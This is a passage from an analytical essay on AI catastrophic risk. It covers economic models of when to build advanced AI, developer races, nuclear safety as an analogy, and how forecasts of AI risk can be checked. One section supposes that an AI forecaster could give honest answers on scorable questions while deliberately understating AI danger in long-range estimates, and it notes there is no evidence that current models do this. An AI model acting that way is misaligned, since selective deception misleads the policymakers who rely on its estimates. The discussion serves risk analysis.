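At a background risk of 0.1% a year, the world has a 99.0% chance of getting through a ten-year delay. The total stays at 10% if *q* falls to 9.1%, so the delay lowers total risk only if it cuts the transition risk by more than about 0.9 percentage points. At 0.5% a year, the cut must exceed about 4.6 points. At 1%, the rate Hellman gives for the failure of nuclear deterrence, it must exceed 9.5 points, which is nearly all of the transition risk.

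We can also use the Forecasting Research Institute's panel to choose *r*. Its answers implied a risk of about 5% from causes other than AI by 2100, or roughly 0.07% a year. A ten-year delay would then need to cut the transition risk by only about 0.6 percentage points.

Few people expect AI to remove every other danger. If some background risk remains after advanced AI arrives, delaying it does less harm, because the delay postpones less protection. The table shows how much a ten-year delay must reduce the transition risk to break even, and how long advanced AI would take to make up for its 10% transition risk, compared with never building it.

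| Effect of AI on background risk | Cut needed, at 0.1% a year | Cut needed, at 0.5% a year | Years to make up for 10%, at 0.1% | Years to make up for 10%, at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes it | 0.9 points | 4.6 points | 105 | 21 |
| Halves it | 0.45 points | 2.3 points | 211 | 42 |
| Leaves it unchanged | 0 | 0 | Never | Never |
| Doubles it | −0.9 points | −4.4 points | Never | Never |

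A negative number means delay lowers total risk even if the transition becomes that much more dangerous in the meantime. This could happen if advanced AI left the world permanently less stable, for example by making powerful weapons cheap.

The last two columns are relevant to whether AI raises or lowers total risk. Suppose the transition to advanced AI carries a 10% risk, and AI then eliminates all background risk. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, AI raises total risk over this century but lowers it over two centuries. At the panel's figure of 0.07% a year, it would take about 150 years to make up for the transition risk.

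### How long it would pay to wait

The ten-year delay was arbitrary. Binder (2021) calculates the best delay in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*. Each extra year of waiting slightly lowers the chance that humanity survives to launch the system, but slightly raises the chance that the launch succeeds. Waiting therefore helps as long as the chance of success grows each year by a larger percentage than the annual background risk.

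Suppose the transition risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth every year, while background risk is 0.1% a year. In the first year, safety research removes one percentage point of transition risk, ten times the background risk from waiting. After about 22 years, the transition risk is down to about 1%, and another year would remove only about 0.1 points, as much as it adds in background risk. Launching then minimizes total risk, at 3.1%. If the transition risk fell by only a hundredth each year, the best delay would be about ten years, and it would lower total risk from 10% to just 9.95%.

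Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses nearly the same mathematics to ask something else. He takes the point of view of people alive today and counts how many years they can expect to live. In his simplest comparison, they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because it would cure ageing. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, then launching raises life expectancy when

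(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

So the 97% doesn't mean that superintelligence reduces catastrophic risk. A launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone would pass the test while raising total catastrophic risk to at least 90%. It would pass because Bostrom's alternative includes ordinary deaths from old age and disease, which don't count as catastrophes.

Ordinary deaths are also why Bostrom's model gives shorter delays than Binder's. An average remaining life of 40 years corresponds to a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which is 25 times Binder's background risk. If the transition risk falls by a tenth a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's formula is when that risk reaches about 19%, while the launch point in Binder's example is 1%. Bostrom left the question of how to minimise existential risk for future work.

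In his more detailed versions, Bostrom notes that background risk may rise while people wait, because AI systems just short of superintelligence could spread biological weapons or provoke a major war. In the break-even case, if such systems raised background risk from 0.5% to 1% a year during a ten-year delay, the delay would have to cut transition risk by 9.5 percentage points rather than 4.6. He adds that a pause could make the transition itself more dangerous if development moved to less careful countries or into secret military projects, or if computing power piled up and caused a sudden jump in capability when the pause ended.

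### How much risk a richer world is worth

The economist Charles Jones starts from economic growth instead of lifespan. In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), as Bostrom summarizes it, a planner chooses how many years to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The basic version assumes the world is safe without the AI, so running it longer always raises the risk of extinction. For example, if the yearly risk were 1%, the total would be 9.6% over ten years and 33% over forty. This version therefore assumes that AI raises total risk, and determines only how much risk the planner should accept.

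The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists often describe this with a number, γ (gamma), which is higher when the value falls faster. Suppose a population consumes four times the level at which life is barely worth living, and is offered a permanent doubling of consumption in exchange for a one-off risk of extinction. If γ is 1, the doubling raises the value of life by half, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 33%. If γ is 2, it raises the value by only a sixth, and the limit is 14%.

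In Jones's model, the planner will tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers ordinary death rates. As with Bostrom's life expectancies, this does not mean that the risk itself is any lower.

### Why faster growth could be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, drop the assumption that standing still is safe. In their first model, the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. The risk at each level counts for as long as the world stays there, so moving twice as fast halves it. They write the sum over all technology levels *A* as

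cumulative risk = ∫ δ(*A*) / speed d*A*

where δ(*A*) is the yearly risk at that level. Here is an invented path in which the world becomes safe after three stages.

| Invented path | Yearly risk | Years, slow growth | Years, fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stage | 0.1% | 50 | 25 |
| Dangerous stage | 0.5% | 40 | 20 |
| Later stage | 0.1% | 50 | 25 |
| **Total risk, whole path** | | **26%** | **14%** |
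| **Total risk, first 50 years** | | **4.9%** | **12.2%** |

Fast growth nearly halves the risk over the whole path, but it more than doubles the risk over the first fifty years because the world reaches the dangerous stage sooner. Someone looking back after those fifty years would have good reason to think that fast growth had been a mistake.

The result requires a final safe stage in which the yearly risk falls towards zero. Without one, catastrophe is certain sooner or later at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people have mostly asserted such a safe future without defending it strongly.

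Their second model gives a reason to expect one. A planner can give up some consumption to reduce risk, for example by banning a dangerous process or paying for pandemic detection. While people are poor, they want consumption more than safety, and risk rises with technology. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less and the future is worth more, so they spend heavily on safety and risk falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve.

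The planner weighs the benefit of consuming 1% more against the extra risk to the value of the whole future. If γ is above 1, that benefit shrinks towards zero as people get richer, while the value of the future levels off. The planner therefore keeps choosing less risk, and risk falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, the value of the future keeps growing, but so does the appeal of consuming more. Risk then falls too slowly, or stops falling, and a catastrophe eventually happens.

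In their illustration, γ is 1.5, the risk today is 0.1% a year and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose the 0.1% to match a figure that economists often cite, and picked some of the other inputs to make the curve easy to see.

All this applies when technology speeds up evenly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which dangerous technology accelerates while protective policies and tools improve at the same pace as before, and the chance of survival falls from above zero to zero. AI could cause this kind of uneven progress, since it could speed up the design of molecules without speeding up the passage of laws.

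### When speed itself is dangerous

Developing a technology can be risky, as well as having it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by letting the yearly risk from development grow with the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). Faster progress also shortens the time spent at each level, so doubling the speed multiplies the total risk from development by 2 to the power ζ − 1. If ζ is 1, each new technology is a separate gamble and speed makes no difference. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles this total risk, perhaps because people have less time to learn from one experiment before they start the next.

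The next table adds the two kinds of risk for ζ = 2, again with invented numbers. Adding them directly is accurate enough when both are small.

| Speed of progress | State risk | Transition risk | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the present speed | 16 points | 1 point | 17 points |
| Present speed | 8 points | 2 points | 10 points |
| Twice as fast | 4 points | 4 points | 8 points |
| Four times as fast | 2 points | 8 points | 10 points |

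Speeding up lowers total risk at first and then raises it. The general result, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), is that the safest speed can be finite but is above zero whenever there is any state risk. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest speed "may easily be high". Whether the world is already above or below that speed depends on ζ and on the size of each risk today, and we cannot learn either from the models.

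If speed affects AI's risk only through the time spent at each capability level, slowing down has no benefit by itself. Gan's model divides the risk of losing control of AI into a monthly risk from operating a system and a fixed risk from each advance in capability. Slower progress adds months of operating risk and leaves the risk from each advance unchanged. In this model, slowing down helps only because it allows more time for safety research, which reduces both risks.

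Gan illustrates this with judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the risk at 75% if development goes at full speed and about 40% under a regime of outside risk assessments. He treats the second case as a twelve-month pause and calculates that safety research would have to remove 8.3% of all later risk each month to produce that result. If the research were half as productive, and the full-speed risk were still 75%, the same formula would give about 57% after the pause. If it achieved nothing, the pause would raise the risk slightly, to 75.7%. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes. He derived the 8.3% from the forecasters' 40%, so it isn't evidence for that 40%.

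### Races between developers

The Kuznets curve requires a planner who acts for everyone. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a problem such as a lack of coordination could prevent the curve from appearing. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of the theory, a commenter argued that countries will develop dangerous technology for fear of being conquered, however rich they are. Currie is more optimistic about wealth in the draft paper *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026). In one of its models, competitors eventually stop racing once they are rich enough. They may still invest less in safety than a planner would, though trust between them or a large lead for one of them helps.

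Competition can make better safety knowledge harmful. In a hypothetical race between two companies, each company values winning at 100, losing to a rival whose system works safely at 50, and catastrophe at 0. If both are careful or both hurry, each has an even chance of winning. If only one hurries, it wins 80% of the time. A careful winner causes a catastrophe 2% of the time, and a hurried one 50%. Then someone publishes a safety technique that cuts both risks by four-fifths, to 0.4% and 10%.

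| Average result for one company | Before the technique | After the technique |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 73.5 | 74.7 |
| It hurries, its rival is careful | 49.8 | 82.0 |
| It is careful, its rival hurries | 39.6 | 55.9 |
| Both hurry | 37.5 | 67.5 |

The technique changes each company's best choice from being careful to hurrying, whatever its rival does. The risk of catastrophe rises from 2% to 10%, and both companies end up worse off, at 67.5 instead of 73.5.

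A technique that removed 99% of each risk would still lead both companies to hurry, but the risk of catastrophe would be only 0.5%. In this race, techniques that remove between about 61% and 96% of the risk make the world more dangerous. With weaker techniques, careful companies have no reason to hurry, while stronger ones make a hurried launch safer than a careful launch was without them.

Binder describes a related effect with a single actor. A government that fears its own destruction faces a higher background risk than humanity as a whole. If it puts that risk at 1% a year, and the transition risk falls by a tenth each year, it will launch an AI system when the transition risk reaches about 9%, although humanity would do better to wait until it reaches 1%. Binder warns that publishing a safety technique could therefore raise total risk, by reducing the transition risk enough for the government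 to launch but not enough for launching to be best for humanity.

However, the technique does harm only if something would otherwise have stopped the government from launching later. Ordinary progress would eventually bring the danger down to 9%, and the government would launch then. Suppose the transition risk is 12% and an unexpected treaty in two years will make everyone wait until it falls to 1%. Without the technique, the government is still waiting when the treaty arrives, and total risk ends up at about 3%. With a technique that cuts the risk to 8% today, the government launches at once and accepts that 8% risk.

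### Which conditions hold

These models are useful because they replace a vague disagreement with specific ones. People may disagree about whether faster AI progress is dangerous because they make different assumptions about background risk, the productivity of safety research, or how developers respond to competition. The models cannot show which assumptions are right.

Background risk alone can change the answer. McAleese's 0.003% a year and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 0.1% both refer to existential catastrophe, but the second is about 33 times the first. To break even, a ten-year delay would have to cut the transition risk by less than 0.03 percentage points at the lower figure and by 0.9 at the higher one. The background risk of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity must be at least as high as that of extinction, so these models' conclusions may not apply to such a catastrophe.

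Economists have estimated γ from how people save and take risks, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several studies that put it above 1. But those studies concern ordinary financial choices, while the model requires an estimate of how governments would trade consumption against extinction. There is no comparable evidence for ζ or for how much risk AI will remove once it arrives. Trials and field data on protective uses cover single tasks, such as repairing software flaws, not background risk as a whole.

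### There may be no single direction

The effect of AI on total risk could also change as AI improves. The next table uses the same formula, with invented risks over a century if AI stayed at each level of capability.

| Invented level of AI | AI-related risk | Other risks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A capable assistant | 1% | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2. Finds software flaws and outbreaks early | 2% | 8% | 9.8% |
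| 3. Can run attacks without expert help | 6% | 9% | 14.5% |
| 4. Reliable, with strong defences in place | 5% | 3% | 7.9% |

Total risk falls from the first level to the second, rises at the third, and falls again at the fourth. Extending the early trend would wrongly suggest that the third level is safer than the second. Comparing only the first and last levels would show a benefit but miss the peak between them. The Forecasting Research Institute's slow and rapid scenarios also provide only two points, so they cannot show whether risk rises or falls steadily between them.

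Several of the models contain such changes. In Gan's scenario, early advances add very little risk, and three-quarters of the danger from full-speed development falls in the last 3 of 18 months, as AI approaches the level at which it surpasses top human experts at virtually everything. Bostrom expects safety research to become much more productive once researchers can study the finished system, so he often recommends building that system quickly and then pausing before using it widely.

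A commenter in *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, another forum discussion, suggested that if risk is low today and would peak at a very high level, it might be better to stop before it rises. In the table, that would mean staying at the second level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer that even a low yearly risk leads to catastrophe if it continues forever. At 9.8% a century, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for a thousand years is about 36%.

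The danger of the third level also depends on how the risk arises. If all of it builds up year by year, crossing that level in two years adds about 0.3% to total risk, and crossing it in twenty adds about 3%. But if most of the risk comes from the first attempts to build and use such systems, crossing faster reduces it only slightly, and developers who rush may increase it.

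## Checking whether the estimates are right

Whether faster AI progress lowers total risk depends on quantities such as background risk, and people who estimate these quantities differently can get opposite answers. The disagreement can't be settled in the usual way, by comparing each estimate with what happens, because that would mean waiting for the catastrophes the estimates are meant to help prevent.

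Waiting to see what happens would tell us little about which estimates are right. Suppose one forecaster gives a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100, another gives 10%, and no catastrophe happens. The first forecaster gave that outcome a 98% chance and the second gave it 90%, so it favours the first by a ratio of only 1.09 to 1. And if governments took the 10% seriously and passed strict laws, the absence of a catastrophe might mean that the forecast was right and the laws worked.

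A risk model has to help people make reasonable decisions, but it doesn't have to predict the future perfectly. Jackson and colleagues therefore ask which weaker standards would be good enough. They draw partly on nuclear safety, where engineers estimated the probability of a disaster before one had happened and later learned something about how good their estimate was.

### The Reactor Safety Study

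By 1975 American commercial reactors had run for roughly 200 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year is a reactor-year) without a core melt, an accident in which the fuel overheats and melts. By the rule of three, that record excluded only rates above about 1.5% per reactor-year. The Reactor Safety Study, which Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, used fault trees and event trees to analyse two plants in detail. It put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, 300 times lower than the 1.5% limit. Its executive summary compared the danger to the public with the danger from meteorites.

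After critics objected, the Commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In 1978 the group recommended using the method more widely, but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It was confident only that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary.

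Two months later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Chernobyl followed in 1986, and in 2011 a tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. The table compares these accidents with the 1975 estimate. It uses rounded figures for reactor-years and leaves out smaller accidents, many of which happened in early or experimental reactors.

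| What we count | Reactor-years | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Observed | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors, to March 1979 | 400 | 0.02 | 1 | 2% |
| US reactors, to today | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 | 22% |
| World, counting accidents | 20,000 | 1 | 3 | 8% |
| World, counting melted reactors | 20,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.4% |

A defender of the study could cite the second row, and a critic could cite the last. The last row is misleading because it treats the three Fukushima reactors as independent, although one tsunami disabled all of them. The Chernobyl reactor also had a very different design from the American plants that Rasmussen's team studied. So after fifty years, the accident record still doesn't establish whether one in 20,000 was right for those plants. It does support the Lewis group's complaint, because a wide range of rates fits the accidents.

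The study identified the causes of accidents better than it estimated the total risk. It had drawn attention to small coolant leaks and operator mistakes when many engineers worried mainly about a large pipe suddenly rupturing. In the Three Mile Island accident, operators made a small coolant leak worse.

### Learning from accidents that stopped short

The Lewis group had also recommended that regulators analyse precursor events as they occurred. An important one had already happened in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators there also reduced the emergency cooling at first. But the reactor was running at low power, and they closed off the leak in time. Nobody made sure that the operators at Three Mile Island learned from the incident.

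After the accident the Commission set up a permanent programme to analyse precursors. Its analysts take a real event, mark the failed parts in the plant's event tree, and calculate the chance that the remaining defences would have failed too.

This lets regulators test part of a risk model without a meltdown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's inputs are that a valve sticks open once in 100 reactor-years, a backup pump fails one time in 50, and operators miss the problem one time in 10. Multiplying these gives one core melt in 50,000 reactor-years. In 1,000 reactor-years, the valve should stick about ten times. If it sticks forty times, that input was too low by a factor of four, and the estimate rises to one core melt in 12,500 reactor-years.

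The check is partial, because the final steps still depend on the model. In 1982, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used precursors from the 1970s to estimate that severe core damage would occur a few times per thousand reactor-years, tens of times the 1975 figure. An industry institute examined the same events but disagreed about how close each had come to disaster, and its estimate was much lower.

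### What reactors had that AI lacks

Reactors of one design operate in much the same way for forty years, so their failures in one decade are evidence about the next. Last year's break-ins are much weaker evidence about next year's, because developers replace AI systems within months.

American reactor operators also have to report certain failures to the regulator, while near misses in AI are poorly documented. Laws could change this, and New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants suggested copying NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the aviation industry needed because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. The participants also wanted legal protection for anyone who discloses a danger in good faith.

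Even with better reporting, we would lack an event tree, which lists what has to fail for an initial fault to become a catastrophe. Engineers can write one for the path from a stuck valve to a melted core because they designed the plant. Nobody has an agreed list of what has to fail between an AI agent breaking into a company's servers and the death of a tenth of humanity, so nobody can calculate how close the Hugging Face attack came to causing that. These steps may also change in response to our defences, unlike those in a nuclear accident. Attackers look for another way in when engineers fix a weakness, and a capable AI system might too.

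Nuclear regulators could also learn from a tolerable accident. Three Mile Island killed nobody directly, and it led to better training and instruments. A catastrophe on the scale considered here would give survivors one data point, but the harm would be unacceptable.

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for the worst events. American nuclear plants had thick containment buildings regardless of the estimated risk of a core melt, which made an error in that estimate less dangerous. The containment building at Three Mile Island held back most of the radioactive material. Touzet and colleagues argue that AI developers cannot yet give comparable guarantees, because training produces systems whose inner workings nobody specified.

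Even if precursor analysis of AI succeeded completely, it would check only half of the quantity. It could improve the estimate of *a*, the risk of an AI-related catastrophe, but would leave AI's effect on other risks as uncertain as before. Rasmussen's team similarly estimated the harm that reactors might cause, but did not try to estimate whether nuclear power lowered total deaths by replacing coal.

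### Partial checks on a risk model

Without outcomes to check against, researchers can still look for errors inside a model, most directly by testing one component at a time. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the results of uplift trials with a model's estimates before using those results as inputs. If experts say that AI raises a novice's chance of completing one step from 20% to 60%, and a trial finds a rise from 20% to 25%, the model's input is clearly wrong.

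Testing steps one by one doesn't show how they fit together. In the laboratory trial with novices, the estimated gain over the whole sequence was less than half what the single-task gains would have implied. Small errors also compound. If the estimates for three steps are each accurate to within 20%, their product could be up to 73% too high or 49% too low. Trials also can't measure the number of attackers or reveal a step that the risk model's builders forgot.

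These trials may also become harder to run. They need a group that works without AI, and Jackson and colleagues expect reliable data on unassisted attacks to become scarce as people use AI for everything. Cotra describes how quickly this can happen. METR ran a randomised trial in which early-2025 AI tools seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When her colleagues there studied late-2025 tools, the design no longer worked, because participants left the study or changed which tasks they submitted to avoid doing their normal work without AI.

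Sensitivity analysis measures how much the result changes when an input changes. In the earlier ransomware example, expected damage with AI was $270 million a year from ten criminal groups. With five groups it would be $135 million, and with fifteen, $405 million. The number of groups therefore deserves careful research. Errors matter less in inputs that hardly affect the result.

An estimate of the net effect is fragile if any plausible input value reverses its sign, and sensitivity analysis is very good at detecting this. In the two-source example, the break-even value of *a* was about 5.2%, well inside the range of published estimates, so the sign would depend on which estimate one used. But sensitivity analysis cannot vary a factor that isn't in the model, and an analyst who changes one input at a time will miss correlated errors.

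Researchers can also check whether a model ranks causes in the same order when different experts supply the numbers. One way to rank causes is by Shapley value, which is a factor's average contribution over every order in which the factors could change. In the ransomware example, AI raises attempts per group from two to three and the chance of success from 10% to 18%, which adds $170 million in damage. The increase in attempts adds $50 million if it comes first and $90 million if it comes second, so its Shapley value is $70 million. The higher chance of success accounts for the other $100 million.

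Now suppose a second group of experts expects four attempts and a 25% chance of success.

| Invented example | Due to more attempts | Due to better success | Total added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group of experts | $70 million | $100 million | $170 million |
| Second group of experts | $175 million | $225 million | $400 million |

Both groups rank success above attempts, so the ranking is stable. If the groups had disagreed, we would know that the advice "work on making attacks fail" depended on whom the researchers asked. But the groups' totals differ by a factor of more than two, which the ranking doesn't show. A ranking can also be stable because every expert has read the same reports. And it can't reflect AI's effect on defenders if the model leaves defenders out.

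Comparing separately built models is the most demanding check, because it can catch a mistake in a model's basic structure. If one team models a single attack step by step, another represents the whole system as a Bayesian network, and their results are close, neither result is likely to be a quirk of its method. Jackson and colleagues note that weather forecasters also weight each model by its record of successful predictions, which improves the combined forecast.

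Weather forecasters can weight models by their past accuracy because they soon see whether each forecast was right. There are no such records for AI catastrophes, and a simple average would count a carefully built model and a carelessly built one equally. Separate teams may also rely on the same benchmark scores and the same small pool of experts, so their models can agree and all be wrong, as can happen when every model leaves out defenders.

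Workshop participants wanted modellers to list every assumption, with the evidence for it, and to update the model when an assumption stops being true. This simple practice may be more useful than any of the methods above. It can show when a model is out of date, though not that the model was ever right. The cyber models that set present-day AI at the level of October 2025, for example, would have needed updating within months.

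### Forecasts whose deadlines have passed

People who give probabilities directly can at least build a track record on questions that resolve soon, so the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included some. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results. The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, and neither group persuaded the other. Since then, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (Forecasting Research Institute) compares the forecasts with the outcomes.

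Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
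| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts may have done better on AI because they expect more from new technology in general, so their accuracy there doesn't show that they were also right to be more worried. Forecasters underestimated AI progress but overestimated climate technology, where the experts did worse. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

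Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend.

That last result shows how limited the test is. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about things that change slowly, and "no change" is a good forecast for both. A forecaster who used the same rule to predict no catastrophe every year would be right until the only year that matters here, when a catastrophe occurs.

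The Institute also checked whether more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so accuracy gives no reason to trust the people who put the risk from AI at 10% over those who put it at 0.1%, or the reverse. A weak correlation could still exist, because a true correlation of 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from zero even if all 169 participants had answered every question. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030 and will test forecasts made eight years ahead, a much shorter span than that of forecasts for 2100.

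The median of the group's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual forecaster by about one standard deviation, so on short-range questions a survey panel's median is better evidence than the view of one famous researcher. On long-range questions, this holds only if people's errors are reasonably independent, and for AI they may not be.

### Can AI forecasters earn our trust?

An AI model can answer thousands of questions, so its track record grows much faster than a person's. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark. The best system came from Cassi AI, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The benchmark takes half its questions from data series, such as share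 prices, and half from prediction platforms, where people bet or vote on events.

"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". It means that chance could easily produce a gap like the one observed. That can be true even when there is a real gap, if there is too little data to detect it. The Institute acknowledges that its superforecasters last took part in 2024, and that the statistical method for comparing them with newer AI becomes less reliable over time.

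Good Judgment, in *Not So Fast*, objected that the superforecasters had mostly worked alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and update do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but its point about teams is based on randomised trials. Contests that the website Metaculus runs between AI systems and professional forecasters also support Good Judgment's side. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the professionals were still ahead of individual AI systems.

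A more serious problem for estimates of catastrophic risk is that everyone on ForecastBench can see the crowd's forecast. Each question from a prediction platform comes with the platform's current price or probability. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by just repeating that number.

| Forecaster, questions from prediction platforms | Score (100 is perfect) |
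|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 |
| The Institute's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none clearly beat it once he allowed for the number of tests. The superforecasters and Cassi AI came closest, but the superforecasters' score depends on only 57 questions. No comparable price exists for a catastrophe in 2100, at least none that informed people have staked money on and will live to collect. The models in the second row had no search tools, so better systems would probably outperform them without a price. Still, most of the skill the benchmark measures in ordinary models seems to come from the price, which we can't give them for a catastrophe in 2100.

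Forecast length matters too. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions resolved so far are mostly the shortest-range ones. Astral Codex Ten mentions one encouraging study of forecasts made twenty-five years ahead, but it tested people, not AI. An ideal experiment would ask an AI model with no knowledge of recent decades to predict them.

AI progress may be an especially bad subject for skilled forecasters. They usually start from how often something has happened and adjust a little, which has made their AI forecasts too cautious year after year. Some experts told Astral Codex Ten that this might be a single mistake, because AI abilities tend to rise together, so one surprise makes dozens of forecasts wrong. If so, the forecasters could still be right about the next five years. Under either explanation, their record on elections and interest rates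 gives little reason to trust their estimates of AI risk.

### When AI estimates the risk from AI

AI forecasters also raise a problem that human forecasters don't. On the Institute's dashboard, AI models estimate the risk from systems like themselves, which Jackson and colleagues call epistemic circularity.

One source of bias is that models probably reproduce the survey estimates in their training data. Forecasts from the dashboard will end up in the training data of later models, and if those models reproduce them, the agreement will look like confirmation. Researchers could limit this by removing published estimates from the training data and checking whether the forecasts change, but that would be expensive and hard to do completely.

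Deliberate bias would be worse, because a track record doesn't protect against it. A system could answer honestly about interest rates and football, where mistakes would show, deliberately understate the danger only in its estimates for 2100, which nobody can score, and still have an excellent record. There is no evidence that current models do this with forecasts, but the better a model's record looks, the more people will rely on the estimates it doesn't cover.

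AI forecasts can still be useful. People also have interests, and a company's staff are hardly neutral about its products. A sensible approach is to ask AI models for reasons, facts and overlooked scenarios that people can check, and to give little weight to a probability given without reasons. Jackson and colleagues likewise favour combining AI estimates with human oversight, partly because policymakers may not accept an AI's estimate even when the AI forecasts well.

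### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Perhaps governments should ignore an estimate that none of these checks can validate, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They reissued the essay in 2026 because they thought the newer estimates were no better. They don't object to forecasts as research, or to companies using them privately. But they argue that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that a forecaster can offer only three kinds of justification.

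Forecasters can't estimate the risk of human extinction through AI from past frequencies, because no past event resembles it closely enough. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents this way because there are many similar drivers. Comparisons with the extinction of animal species or with the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent system.

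A reliable theory could take the place of past cases. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, and physicists can work out how much dust an impact would throw up. Technological progress and government policy follow no such laws. Any estimate from a model would also have to allow for the chance that the model is wrong, which can't be calculated from the model itself. Suppose a model gives a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it is seriously flawed and the risk is actually 1%. The total risk is then about one in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from a guess about the model.

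The remaining basis for the estimates is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the 75th-percentile estimate of extinction risk from AI among AI experts was 12%, at least 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate among superforecasters. Participants' written reasons contained speculation that anybody might offer and hardly any quantitative models.

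They add that a track record can't validate these judgements, because scoring rules barely penalise people who exaggerate very small risks. In their thought experiment, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%. Each answers a separate set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Showing that the first forecaster is better would take about a hundred million questions under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under the Brier score.

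### How well the case holds up

The arguments that estimates of extinction risk lack grounding in past frequencies or theory are hard to answer. The history of nuclear reactors supports them, since analysts could not pin down an accident rate even with real accidents to study and a complete plan of the plant. The arguments are weaker for smaller harms such as fraud and ransomware. These have past frequencies, and researchers can test individual steps of an attack, so estimates of AI's contribution to them have some of the grounding that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. In this respect, the death of a tenth of humanity is much closer to extinction than to these smaller harms.

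The argument about track records is overstated. The enormous numbers arise because only one question in a hundred concerns a rare event, and the scores on all the others obscure the difference. Organisers could instead ask only about rare events. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events, about three should happen, and the chance that none does is only 5%. A few hundred questions could therefore expose someone who turns one-in-a-million risks into 1% risks. The method becomes impractical for very small probabilities, since checking estimates of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 events. Accuracy about rare earthquakes and coups also may not carry over to AI.

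Narayanan and Kapoor say that if we trust anyone's estimates, we should trust those of forecasting specialists, because domain experts usually forecast worse. But on the tournament questions that have resolved, the two groups were equally accurate overall, and the domain experts did better on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend forecasting AI milestones instead of extinction, because skill at forecasting milestones can be measured. The measurements so far show that people are bad at it.

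Their treatment of bias is also one-sided. They discuss several reasons forecasters might exaggerate the risk, such as the kind of person who goes into AI safety, but set aside reasons for underestimating it. They defend this by saying that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That principle is reasonable for making law, but it has no bearing on the size of the risk.

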